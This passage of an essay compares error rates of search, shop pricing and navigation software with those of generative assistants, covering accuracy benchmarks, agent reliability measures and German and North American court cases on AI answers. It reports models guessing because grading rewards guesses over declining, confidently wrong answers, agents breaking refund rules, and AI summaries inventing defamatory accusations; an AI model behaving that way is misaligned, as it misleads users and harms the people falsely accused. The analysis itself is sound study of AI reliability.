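1/1 + 2/1.58 + 3/2 = 3.76

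The reversed list contains exactly the same pages but gets 79% of the best possible score. The missing 21% reflects the order of the pages, not the share that are wrong, so the score is not comparable to an assistant's accuracy on factual questions.

When search results are poorly ordered, users are less likely to find what they want, though they may not notice. Bing Pan and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, tracked the eyes of college students as they searched. Some students saw Google's results in their normal order, while others saw them with the top two swapped or the whole list reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries lower down were more relevant. Those given a worse order examined the results more carefully but still completed fewer search tasks successfully.

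The students' trust was reasonable because Google's normal order was usually good, so clicking near the top saved effort. But they kept doing it when the links were no longer in a good order, and their extra scrutiny only partly made up for this. The experiment used students and lists of links from nearly two decades ago, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

### Prices and orders

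Wrong prices are easier to define. *Handbook 130*, a set of model rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a procedure for inspecting shops that use scanners. Inspectors compare displayed prices with those charged at the till, and the shop passes if at least 98% of the sampled items match.

So a shop can pass with one wrong price in fifty, the same rate that sounded like an emergency for an online shop. The handbook's error rate is per item, not per customer. If exactly 2% of items were priced wrongly and the errors were independent, a customer buying 30 different items would have a 45% chance of finding at least one wrong price.

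The 98% is a pass mark, not a measurement of how often shops get prices wrong. It also fits online shops poorly. Scanner errors often arise because a paper shelf label doesn't match the shop's database. Online, the product page and the checkout usually use the same record, so their prices are more likely to match, though both will be wrong if the record is wrong.

An online shop's error rate depends on whether it counts items or orders. If a shop sends out 1,000 orders of five items each and gets one item wrong in 20 of them, its error rate is 0.4% by item and 2% by order. Some of those mistakes may come from warehouse workers picking up the wrong box rather than from the software. The rate of failed payments can also mislead, because a payment system that declines an expired card has worked correctly.

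A claim that online shopping is nearly error-free needs separate figures for wrong prices, wrong orders and payments that wrongly failed, and the NIST pass mark does not provide them. Figures for maps are also lacking. The 97% has no published definition of accuracy, and Lin and colleagues found no official record from which to calculate a rate of dangerous routes. Uncounted errors may contribute as much as actual reliability to many people's impression that conventional software hardly ever fails.

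### Why people put up with it

People might tolerate errors in everyday software because they notice them quickly, can see other options on the same screen, can undo the result, or don't bear the loss themselves. All four explanations could apply to a wrong price at an online checkout. A shopper may notice the error before paying, choose another seller or return the goods, and if the shop made the mistake, it will often bear the cost.

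Quick discovery also explains much of why people accept wrong arrival estimates, since every driver learns the actual time on arrival. But discovering an error helps only if it happens before the harm. A lorry driver learns that a bridge is too low on hitting it. Search users often never discover that a better page was further down the list, so they can hardly be said to accept the error. Their continued use of search is weak evidence that they would tolerate it if they knew.

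Search engines offer the most alternatives on one screen, yet the students Bing Pan studied made limited use of them. Alternatives can even add to the danger if people cannot tell them apart. Lin and colleagues describe a Canadian couple whose device offered routes through rural Nevada without the information they needed to choose between them. They took the "shortest" route, which included a poorly maintained road. They were stranded there for 49 days, and the husband died.

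Drivers can also check the map against the road itself, but they need to know what to look for, and the people who most need a map are often the least able to catch its mistakes. Of the incidents in which Lin and colleagues could tell where the driver came from, 78% involved people from outside the area. People probably use navigation more on unfamiliar roads, so that figure does not prove that each journey there is riskier. Still, a local might have known about the bridge at Snow Creek.

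People accept most ordinary failures largely because they can undo them. A driver who takes a wrong turn can turn round, and someone who finds a café closed can go to another. Even among the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected, 39 caused no more than serious inconvenience. But being able to undo errors cannot explain why people keep using maps despite deaths.

Unlike an online shopper, a driver gets no refund when a map's error wastes an hour, and the error can also affect people who never opened the app. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes how navigation systems send Easter holiday traffic off the motorway at San Bernardino in Switzerland and into nearby villages, where it blocks the roads for residents. Thirteen of the crashes in Lin and colleagues' collection involved pedestrians or cyclists. Drivers may tolerate a map's errors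 partly because they do not have to take this harm to others into account.

Often, though, the user bears the loss. The European speed-limit rule leaves responsibility with the driver. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching case for business law courses, notes that North Carolina allows a defence of contributory negligence, which can defeat a claim if the injured person was also careless. The prospect of compensation therefore does little to explain why people trust maps with their lives.

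### Why people still use maps after the deaths

None of the four explanations covers deaths, which nobody can reverse or adequately compensate. People probably accept that risk more because such deaths are rare. Spread over six years and set against Google's figure of a billion kilometres a day, the 52 deaths come to about one reported death per 42 billion km. This is not a fatality rate, because the numbers come from different years and sets of products, and the news reports are incomplete. But even if journalists had missed 99 of every 100 deaths, there would be one per 420 million km, a distance that someone driving 15,000 km a year with navigation would take 28,000 years to cover.

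The same driver gets a benefit on almost every trip. Lin and colleagues add that navigation has probably saved many lives by guiding people to emergency help and keeping them from getting lost. Nobody has compared the number of lives saved with the number of deaths, but a driver choosing between an app and a paper map could reasonably prefer the app without believing it is free of dangerous errors. Some people want to compare assistants with their alternatives in the same way.

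People may also accept map errors because they blame the driver. News reports of these incidents often quote bystanders who wonder how anyone could have driven into the water, or missed road signs in several languages. People who blame a foolish driver can go on thinking that the map is reliable and that they are too sensible to make the same mistake. Lin and colleagues object to blaming users alone, and argue that designers should build systems that prevent such mistakes. They suggest, for example, that apps take account of the weather and the type of vehicle, and leave a road out of their routes until they have good data on its surface and clearance. The Swiss-funded researchers instead favour giving drivers more responsibility.

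People's acceptance of map errors also has limits that an average error rate does not capture. Residents of Hickory knew about one error, and at least one of them, according to the lawsuit, reported it long before anyone died. The family's complaint alleges that Google left this deadly error in place after people had pointed it out, although correcting it meant changing the record of a single road. The complaint does not demand a map without mistakes.

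## Tests of how often generative assistants are wrong

Researchers have published far more error rates for generative assistants than Google has for its maps. The figures range from about 2% to nearly 70% because both the models and the tests differ. Some tests use questions that only an expert could answer, while others involve counting coffee mugs in a picture. Some let the assistant search the web, and some score "I don't know" as a failure.

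### Google's AI Overviews

Google displays a warning with its AI Overviews that they may include mistakes. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test of their accuracy that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI developed to test language models. The overviews were wrong for 15% of the searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and for 9% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

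The overviews also became harder to check. Oumi looked at whether the pages Google linked to supported its answers. Among the correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

Someone who clicks through to check an answer will therefore often find that the linked page doesn't settle whether it is right, but that is not a good reason to reject the answer. In February, about 51% of all answers were right but not fully supported, and 9% were wrong. A user who rejected every answer that wasn't fully supported would reject more than five right answers for each wrong one, even if none of the wrong answers had a supporting link.

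Google sometimes found the right page and still gave the wrong answer. It found a site that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then answered that nothing showed he had ever been admitted. Another question concerned a river on the western side of Goldsboro, a city in North Carolina. Google found a tourism site with the answer, the Little River, but named the Neuse.

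The Decoder adds that, at Google's scale, this accuracy still means millions of wrong answers every hour. Reaching such a total requires applying the 9% error rate to everything people type into Google, which Oumi's test doesn't justify. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a screening round, so they are probably harder than most searches. If one factual search in ten were as hard as these questions, and Google got 9% of the hard ones wrong but only 1% of the rest, its overall error rate on factual searches would be 1.8%, a fifth of the measured figure. Many searches aren't questions, as when someone types a bank's name to reach its website.

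The marking adds more uncertainty. Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi, to check the answers, because checking thousands by hand was impractical. When most answers are right, even a few marking mistakes can distort the error rate. If the true rate were 5% and the marker misjudged 4% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones, the measured rate would be 8.6%. Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", and argued that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for.

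A larger sample would not solve these problems, since sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. The improvement between the two rounds is more reliable than either figure, because hard questions and imperfect marking affected both rounds.

Oumi did not check the ordinary search results for the same questions. Some people who read a wrong overview would otherwise have read a wrong web page, and others would have found the right answer. Without that comparison, even an exact count of wrong overviews would not be enough to tell whether Google's users are better or worse informed than before.

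### When a model can decline to answer

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test that treats a wrong answer differently from no answer. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, aiming to make them hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

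A second AI model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heat content of a fuel called coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main scores are:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

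Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

The difference is large for current models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. By the test's formulas, Carbon's accuracy A and share of wrong answers W satisfy A − W = 0.54 and W = 0.11 × (1 − A), so A is about 0.59 and W about 0.05.

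| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Partly correct or declined | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, of all answers marked right or wrong | 24% | 7% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gets 22% of the questions wrong, so its hallucination rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of its answers are false. It gives nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. A user who can easily check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1. By these figures, Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

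A model with a low hallucination rate can also make frequent errors. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lower rates. It failed to answer 84% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or 22% of all questions. More than half of its answers marked right or wrong were therefore wrong. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the same test with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, because it answered more questions correctly.

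A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate and a net score of zero. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. It must therefore get fewer than 4% of all questions wrong, but its hallucination rate alone does not show how many it gets right.

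Comparisons over time also need care. Artificial Analysis cut the revised test to 3,000 questions, removed those that had become too easy and added new ones. Most models therefore score lower on it without having become worse. New models also change the ranking quickly. By 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

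All of these figures are for assistants that could not look things up. A web search would let an assistant answer many questions it cannot answer from memory, but Google's mistakes about Yo-Yo Ma and the Little River show that it can still be wrong after finding the right page. The instruction to answer only when confident also affects the figures, and few people include it in an ordinary question.

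### Why models guess

In the original test, the models were told that declining was better than answering wrongly. All but one still attempted at least 65% of the questions, and none of the models got more than 39% fully right.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on grading that rewards a guess over "I don't know". On a test of 100 questions, a model that knows 60 answers and declines the other 40 scores 60%. A model that knows the same 60 but guesses the rest, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time, scores 68% on average and gives 32 wrong answers. Ranking by accuracy would put the second model first.

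Jackson and colleagues summarise the argument that such grading reinforces overconfidence during post-training, when developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant.

Under the net score, the guesser gets 68 − 32 = 36 points and the cautious model still gets 60. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

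That helps only if the model can identify the questions it would get wrong. The high attempt rates in the original test fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation, but they would also fit a model that could not identify those questions. Carbon's and Argon's results suggest that some models can now identify many of them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the company's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations.

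The index combines nine tests and still gives more weight to knowing answers, because Artificial Analysis assigns 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. In the example above, that 5% is enough to make declining score higher than guessing. A model that declined the 40 questions it didn't know would earn 11 points in total, 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it guessed, it would earn 6.8 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations, because every question it missed would be a wrong answer rather than a declined one.

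### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An assistant's score on expert questions is a poor guide to its performance on tasks that most people find easy. Humanity's First Exam, the test by Kelly and colleagues, consists of 544 of these easy tasks, and more than half include an image. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The tasks come in 136 groups of four. Those in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

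Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each task, without web search or other tools. The usual score is the share of attempts that are right. Their stricter score is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four tasks in a group four times.

One mistake can reduce the stricter score sharply. Suppose a model gets three tasks in a group right on all six runs, and the fourth right on five of six. It has succeeded on 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs on the last task, and only five of them avoid the failed run. The model's score for the group is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

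| Model | Single attempts right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The first column gives the error rate for a person who asks one question once, or for a company that wants to know how many of its next 1,000 requests will go wrong. In the last column, all 16 attempts must be right, so the five best models' average of 86% does not mean that they are wrong 14% of the time. That column matters when a single mistake spoils a whole batch of work, or when someone tries an assistant on a few examples and assumes it will handle similar ones.

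Most models could do nearly every kind of task at least some of the time, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. When one of the 12 best models failed at all in a group of four tasks, it usually failed on only one of them and got the other three right on all six runs. Someone who tried only those three would not have seen a failure.

Different models often failed on the same task. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although it followed the same logic as the other three versions. A second assistant may therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

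Four people also attempted the original task from each group, using at most pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The best models scored higher. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image.

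A person could catch many of these errors by looking at the picture again, even if the model is more accurate overall. Someone who needs the picture described, perhaps because of poor eyesight, is much less likely to notice a mistake.

The human figure also gives only a partial comparison. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat each task or try all four versions, so nobody knows how often people would get 16 in a row right. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also discarded tasks that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised the human score.

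### Whether users could spot the errors

A wrong answer does less harm if it expresses doubt. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model look for expressions of doubt in failed answers. It found them for 39% of the tasks that Anthropic's models failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not check how often the same models express doubt in correct answers, and a model that hedged every answer would score 100%, so these figures do not show whether doubt is a useful warning.

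Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, did compare right and wrong answers, but for a much weaker model. They tested a small Apple model that runs on the user's device and that developers can build into their apps. Its stated confidence averaged about 99% on factual questions, whether its answers were right or wrong, and 68% of those answers were both confident and wrong.

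One test measured 15 features that a user could see in 3,019 confident answers, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A statistical program then used only these features to estimate which answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it would rate the right answer as more likely to be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Looking for a hesitant tone or a vague answer would therefore barely help users spot errors.

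The same model also did badly on questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. It answered 69% of them confidently instead of pointing out the false premise. Three other small models did so 7% to 26% of the time, so a small model does not have to fail this often.

Pandey and colleagues reduced the errors by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed. In their test, the share of cases in which the model confidently made up an answer fell from 75% to 3%, and the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 43% to 83%. The method needs several times as much computing and produces fewer answers.

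Asking the same question repeatedly would probably be less useful for catching errors in the best current models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.1% of the tasks in Humanity's First Exam wrong on all four attempts, and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only about 0.4%. Repetition cannot expose an error that is the same each time, and such errors may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

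### Agents and the four dimensions of reliability

An agent that issues refunds or edits files can do more damage than an assistant that only answers questions. Rabanser and colleagues identified four dimensions of reliability from how engineers judge it in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and industrial processes. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or a user rewords a request. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

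They divide these into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The one for consistent outcomes is

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on which the agent completes a given task. If it succeeds on all five runs, the task scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because this measure is about repeatability and not success. Its owner can at least learn to give that task to someone else.

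Another measure, the Brier score, compares an agent's stated confidence with what happened:

Brier measure = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence that it completed a task, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Suppose an agent completes eight tasks out of ten and says it is 90% sure every time. Each success adds 0.01 to the sum of squared differences and each failure adds 0.81, so the agent scores 0.83. A second agent also completes eight, but says it is 95% sure of those and 30% sure of the two it failed, so it scores 0.98. Both agents complete the same number of tasks, but only the second gives its user a good idea of which two results to check.

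Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In another set, the agents acted as airline customer-service staff, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have a good average.

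Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general ones. Newer agents broke fewer rules, but their consistency changed little. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures but remained sensitive to rewording, the reverse of what one might expect from software. The most common rule violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

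Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency comes from the formula for consistency. If an agent improves from completing each task on 10% of runs to completing it on 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, even though it succeeds five times as often. If it then improves to 99%, consistency rises to 0.96. Agents in the middle of that range can therefore be expected to improve quickly with little gain in consistency, which does not show that the problem will last. The finding still matters to anyone using such an agent today, because nobody can safely leave it a task that it completes only half the time.

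The tasks also limit the evidence. The customer-service set has only 26, because an earlier review found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 than on the full set, so errors in the tasks caused some of the agents' apparent mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one setup for each set of tasks, and the newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models in Humanity's First Exam.

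### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. Testing over weeks can show whether answers stay right, which repeating a question several times in one session cannot. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, people marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

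Full Fact judged the answers on five criteria: accuracy; whether the chatbot cited good sources and admitted uncertainty; whether its information was current; whether it gave materially the same answer each time; and whether it treated democratic questions in a balanced way. An answer can therefore fall short without containing a false sentence, for example by giving a correct figure with no source.

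Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation about the sensitive civic questions. However, chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, although England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often have different rules. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

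Tests made of questions with one fixed answer tend to leave out errors that depend on the user's circumstances. AA-Omniscience, for instance, includes the necessary context in every question. Outside such tests, a person in Scotland may lose money by following an English rule about benefits. Outdated answers are a different kind of error, because an assistant that hasn't changed can become wrong when the facts change.

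This level of detail limited the test to a small number of questions. Asking one question on each of 70 days produces 70 answers, which are good evidence of whether the answer changes but cover only one question. Full Fact's results can therefore identify weaknesses that deserve attention, but they cannot establish an error rate for civic information in general.

### From test scores to everyday use

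Test questions are usually much clearer than the ones people ask. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite or discard ambiguous questions when they prepared AA-Omniscience. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, meaning how far a person who breaks a contract must pay for the indirect results of the breach. The final version specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A law student might well type the first version, and a good assistant would ask which country or court the student meant. The test cannot measure how often assistants do that.

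Most of these tests also grade only a single date, name, number or choice, whereas an assistant asked to plan a trip or explain a diagnosis may make a dozen factual claims. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 18% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one error. A tester could report either 2% or 18% as the same assistant's error rate. Neither figure would show whether an error was in something important, such as a train time, or in a remark about the station's architecture.

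The product that someone uses may not perform like the model in the test. Kelly and colleagues ran the models in their main comparison at the highest level of reasoning effort they evaluated, which usually means that the model reasons for longer before it answers. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on single attempts rose from 2.2% to 5.1%. A company that chose the lower setting to save time or money would offer a noticeably less reliable assistant under the same name. But web search, a calculator or a program that checks the output can prevent errors that the model would make by itself.

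People also react to an assistant's answers by rephrasing a question after a strange reply, pasting in a missing document, or avoiding subjects it has handled badly. These habits could make errors less frequent in ordinary use than in a test. Other habits, such as asking about subjects they know nothing about or including a false assumption in a question, could make errors more frequent. A test that sends each question once, without a follow-up, measures neither effect.

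A company could estimate its assistant's everyday error rate by having experts check a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission. The sample would not have to be enormous unless errors were very rare. By the rule of three, 300 conversations without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%. Checking the conversations would be harder than collecting them, because they have no answer key and an expert might need an hour to establish whether a paragraph about tax is right. Tests on real office work face the same difficulty. The experts would also need to know what the user did next, since a wrong tax deadline does no harm if the user looked up the correct one before filing.

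## How courts and regulators treat the two kinds of product

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The court concluded that an overview is Google's own statement, so Google is liable for it and the German rules that protect search engines do not apply.

### The claims about the publishers

One of the publishers owns 12 imprints and runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, two searches with those words produced overviews that began with "Yes" and confirmed the suspicion. Between them, the overviews claimed that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, billed them after phone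 calls that never happened, ignored written complaints and kept changing its name to avoid identification. They ended with advice for victims.

The AI had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers. A reader who clicked on the link and found a different name could have taken it as confirmation, because the overview had already claimed that the publisher often changed its name.

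The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, the same search terms also began to produce overviews containing a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

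Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the original text, so there was no longer any danger of repetition. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the judges disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims came back, and nobody could reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. A shop that had corrected a price in its database could rule out the software showing the old price again.

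The order carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and it offered bad customer reviews as evidence. The court found that the reviews described poor service, not tricks to sign people up. The publishers lost on two points. The judges considered the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not disproved it. They also objected to a statement that neither overview contained.

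### Why the search-engine rulings did not protect Google

Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018, the court held that a search engine does not have to check web pages before listing them and must act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it cannot investigate what they claim. The court also reasoned that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check could put them out of business.

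The other ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. The federal judges considered Google responsible in principle for the suggestions because its own program generates them, but they required Google to act only after it learned of a possible violation.

The Munich judges found that an overview goes well beyond both, because it answers the question in its own words and arranges the material under its own headings. Above all, these overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked the overviews against their source pages without contacting anyone. The argument that search engines are indispensable did not apply, because people can search the internet well without overviews.

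The judges were also concerned that the publishers would have nobody else to sue, because the law firm had written its warning about a different company and Google's software had attached it to the publishers. UTS (2026), a commentary from an Australian university, describes a similar case from 2025. A graphic designer in Sydney illustrated a newspaper story about the 1970 disappearance of a three-year-old girl, and the newspaper credited the designer. Google's AI summary then named the designer as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error. The newspaper had published nothing false, so it had nothing to retract.

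This reasoning does not depend on how often overviews are wrong. Courts treat classic search more leniently because it points to other people's statements, not because judges have found it more accurate. The court applied to AI overviews the existing standard for people and newspapers that make factual claims about others.

The ruling is narrow. The publishers asked only for an order to stop, not for compensation. Under German law, a court can give such an order to someone who causes this kind of violation even if they were not careless. The judges also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. They saw arguments for a duty that begins only after a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. However, they rejected Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations.

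### "Users can check"

Google argued at the hearing that its links let users check an overview, and that users know they should not blindly trust text written by AI. The judges accepted that this might be true, but did not think it freed Google from responsibility. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete claim, German courts judge it on its own, because many people will read only that. An overview is also complete in itself, and the judges found nothing in it to suggest it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link.

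Google's warning about possible mistakes is in small grey text at the end of the overview, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The German law firm could not tell from the judgment whether the warning was already there in January. It suggests putting a prominent warning at the top, but this would address only some of the court's objections, because a reader who saw the warning could still believe that the publisher was a fraud.

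Checking the links may not show whether an answer is correct, since Oumi found that they often don't fully support even correct answers. A reader with no interest in the publisher has little reason to investigate further.

Google disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, Foo reported for Reuters on 12 June (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). It said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of overviews were accurate. A day earlier, it had repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026). The judgment is provisional. Google had a month to appeal to the higher regional court, and TCI Law did not know whether it had.

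Google may well be right that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate, and that average matters to someone deciding whether to use them. But the publishers had to deal with one false answer, shown to people who were considering buying from them, and Google's correct answers to other questions did not make it any less false.

### Other German courts

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case in which a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. A former chief physician at a university hospital learned that Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat-like format, was attributing another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to him. This happened when people searched for his name together with the German word for being released from one's duties. He wrote to Google the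 same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either.

The Aachen judges remarked that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the claims as false. Handling complaints this way would be cheap but not obviously reliable. An assistant that readily accepts corrections would also delete true statements that people want hidden, so before relying on it, Google would have to measure how often it keeps false statements and how often it deletes true ones.

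LG Berlin II (2026), another regional court, took a different view four days after the Munich judgment. It dismissed a perfume company's suit over Google's overviews and AI Mode, which had listed cheap imitations beside the company's brand names. A company infringes a trade mark only if it actively uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The judges found that Google did not steer the content of the answers and merely provided the technical means to present other websites' content.

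The Berlin ruling can be reconciled with the Munich one, which held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms. Google can control how its system works without choosing each sentence. The courts were also answering different questions, since the Berlin judges asked who uses a brand name to sell perfume and the Munich judges asked who had made a false accusation. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* notes that the perfume answers seem to have summarised the websites fairly accurately. The article nevertheless questions whether Google lacks decisive influence, since Google picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answers look. The Berlin decision is therefore weak evidence that Google could publish an invented accusation without consequences.

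Other German rulings support the Munich court's position. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview in question was not false. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling based on unfair-competition law. He sees the rulings as converging on the principle that whoever offers such a system to the public is responsible for its output. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which will therefore probably give the first ruling on the issue that lower courts across Germany will follow.

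### A warning that worked: Walters v. OpenAI

Walters v. OpenAI, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, showed how much a warning can help a provider. The radio host Mark Walters sued over an answer that ChatGPT had given to Frederick Riehl, a journalist who had asked for a summary of a lawsuit and supplied a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real lawsuit did not mention Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

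The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable company in its position. Walters's argument would have put OpenAI at fault simply for offering a product that can make mistakes. Finally, Walters had suffered no loss and had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

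The Georgia ruling relied on more than the general warning. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document he wanted summarised, and he had other material about the lawsuit to check the answer against. Someone who searched for Verlagshaus24, by contrast, got an emphatic "Yes" and a source that seemed to support it. The legal tests also differed. Walters wanted damages and had to show that OpenAI was at fault, whereas the publishers only had to show that a false and damaging statement might be repeated. The Georgia ruling therefore does not establish, even in Georgia, that every notice at the bottom of a page is a defence.

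### The operator's duty: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Warnings are a weaker defence for a company whose chatbot answers questions about the company's own business. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

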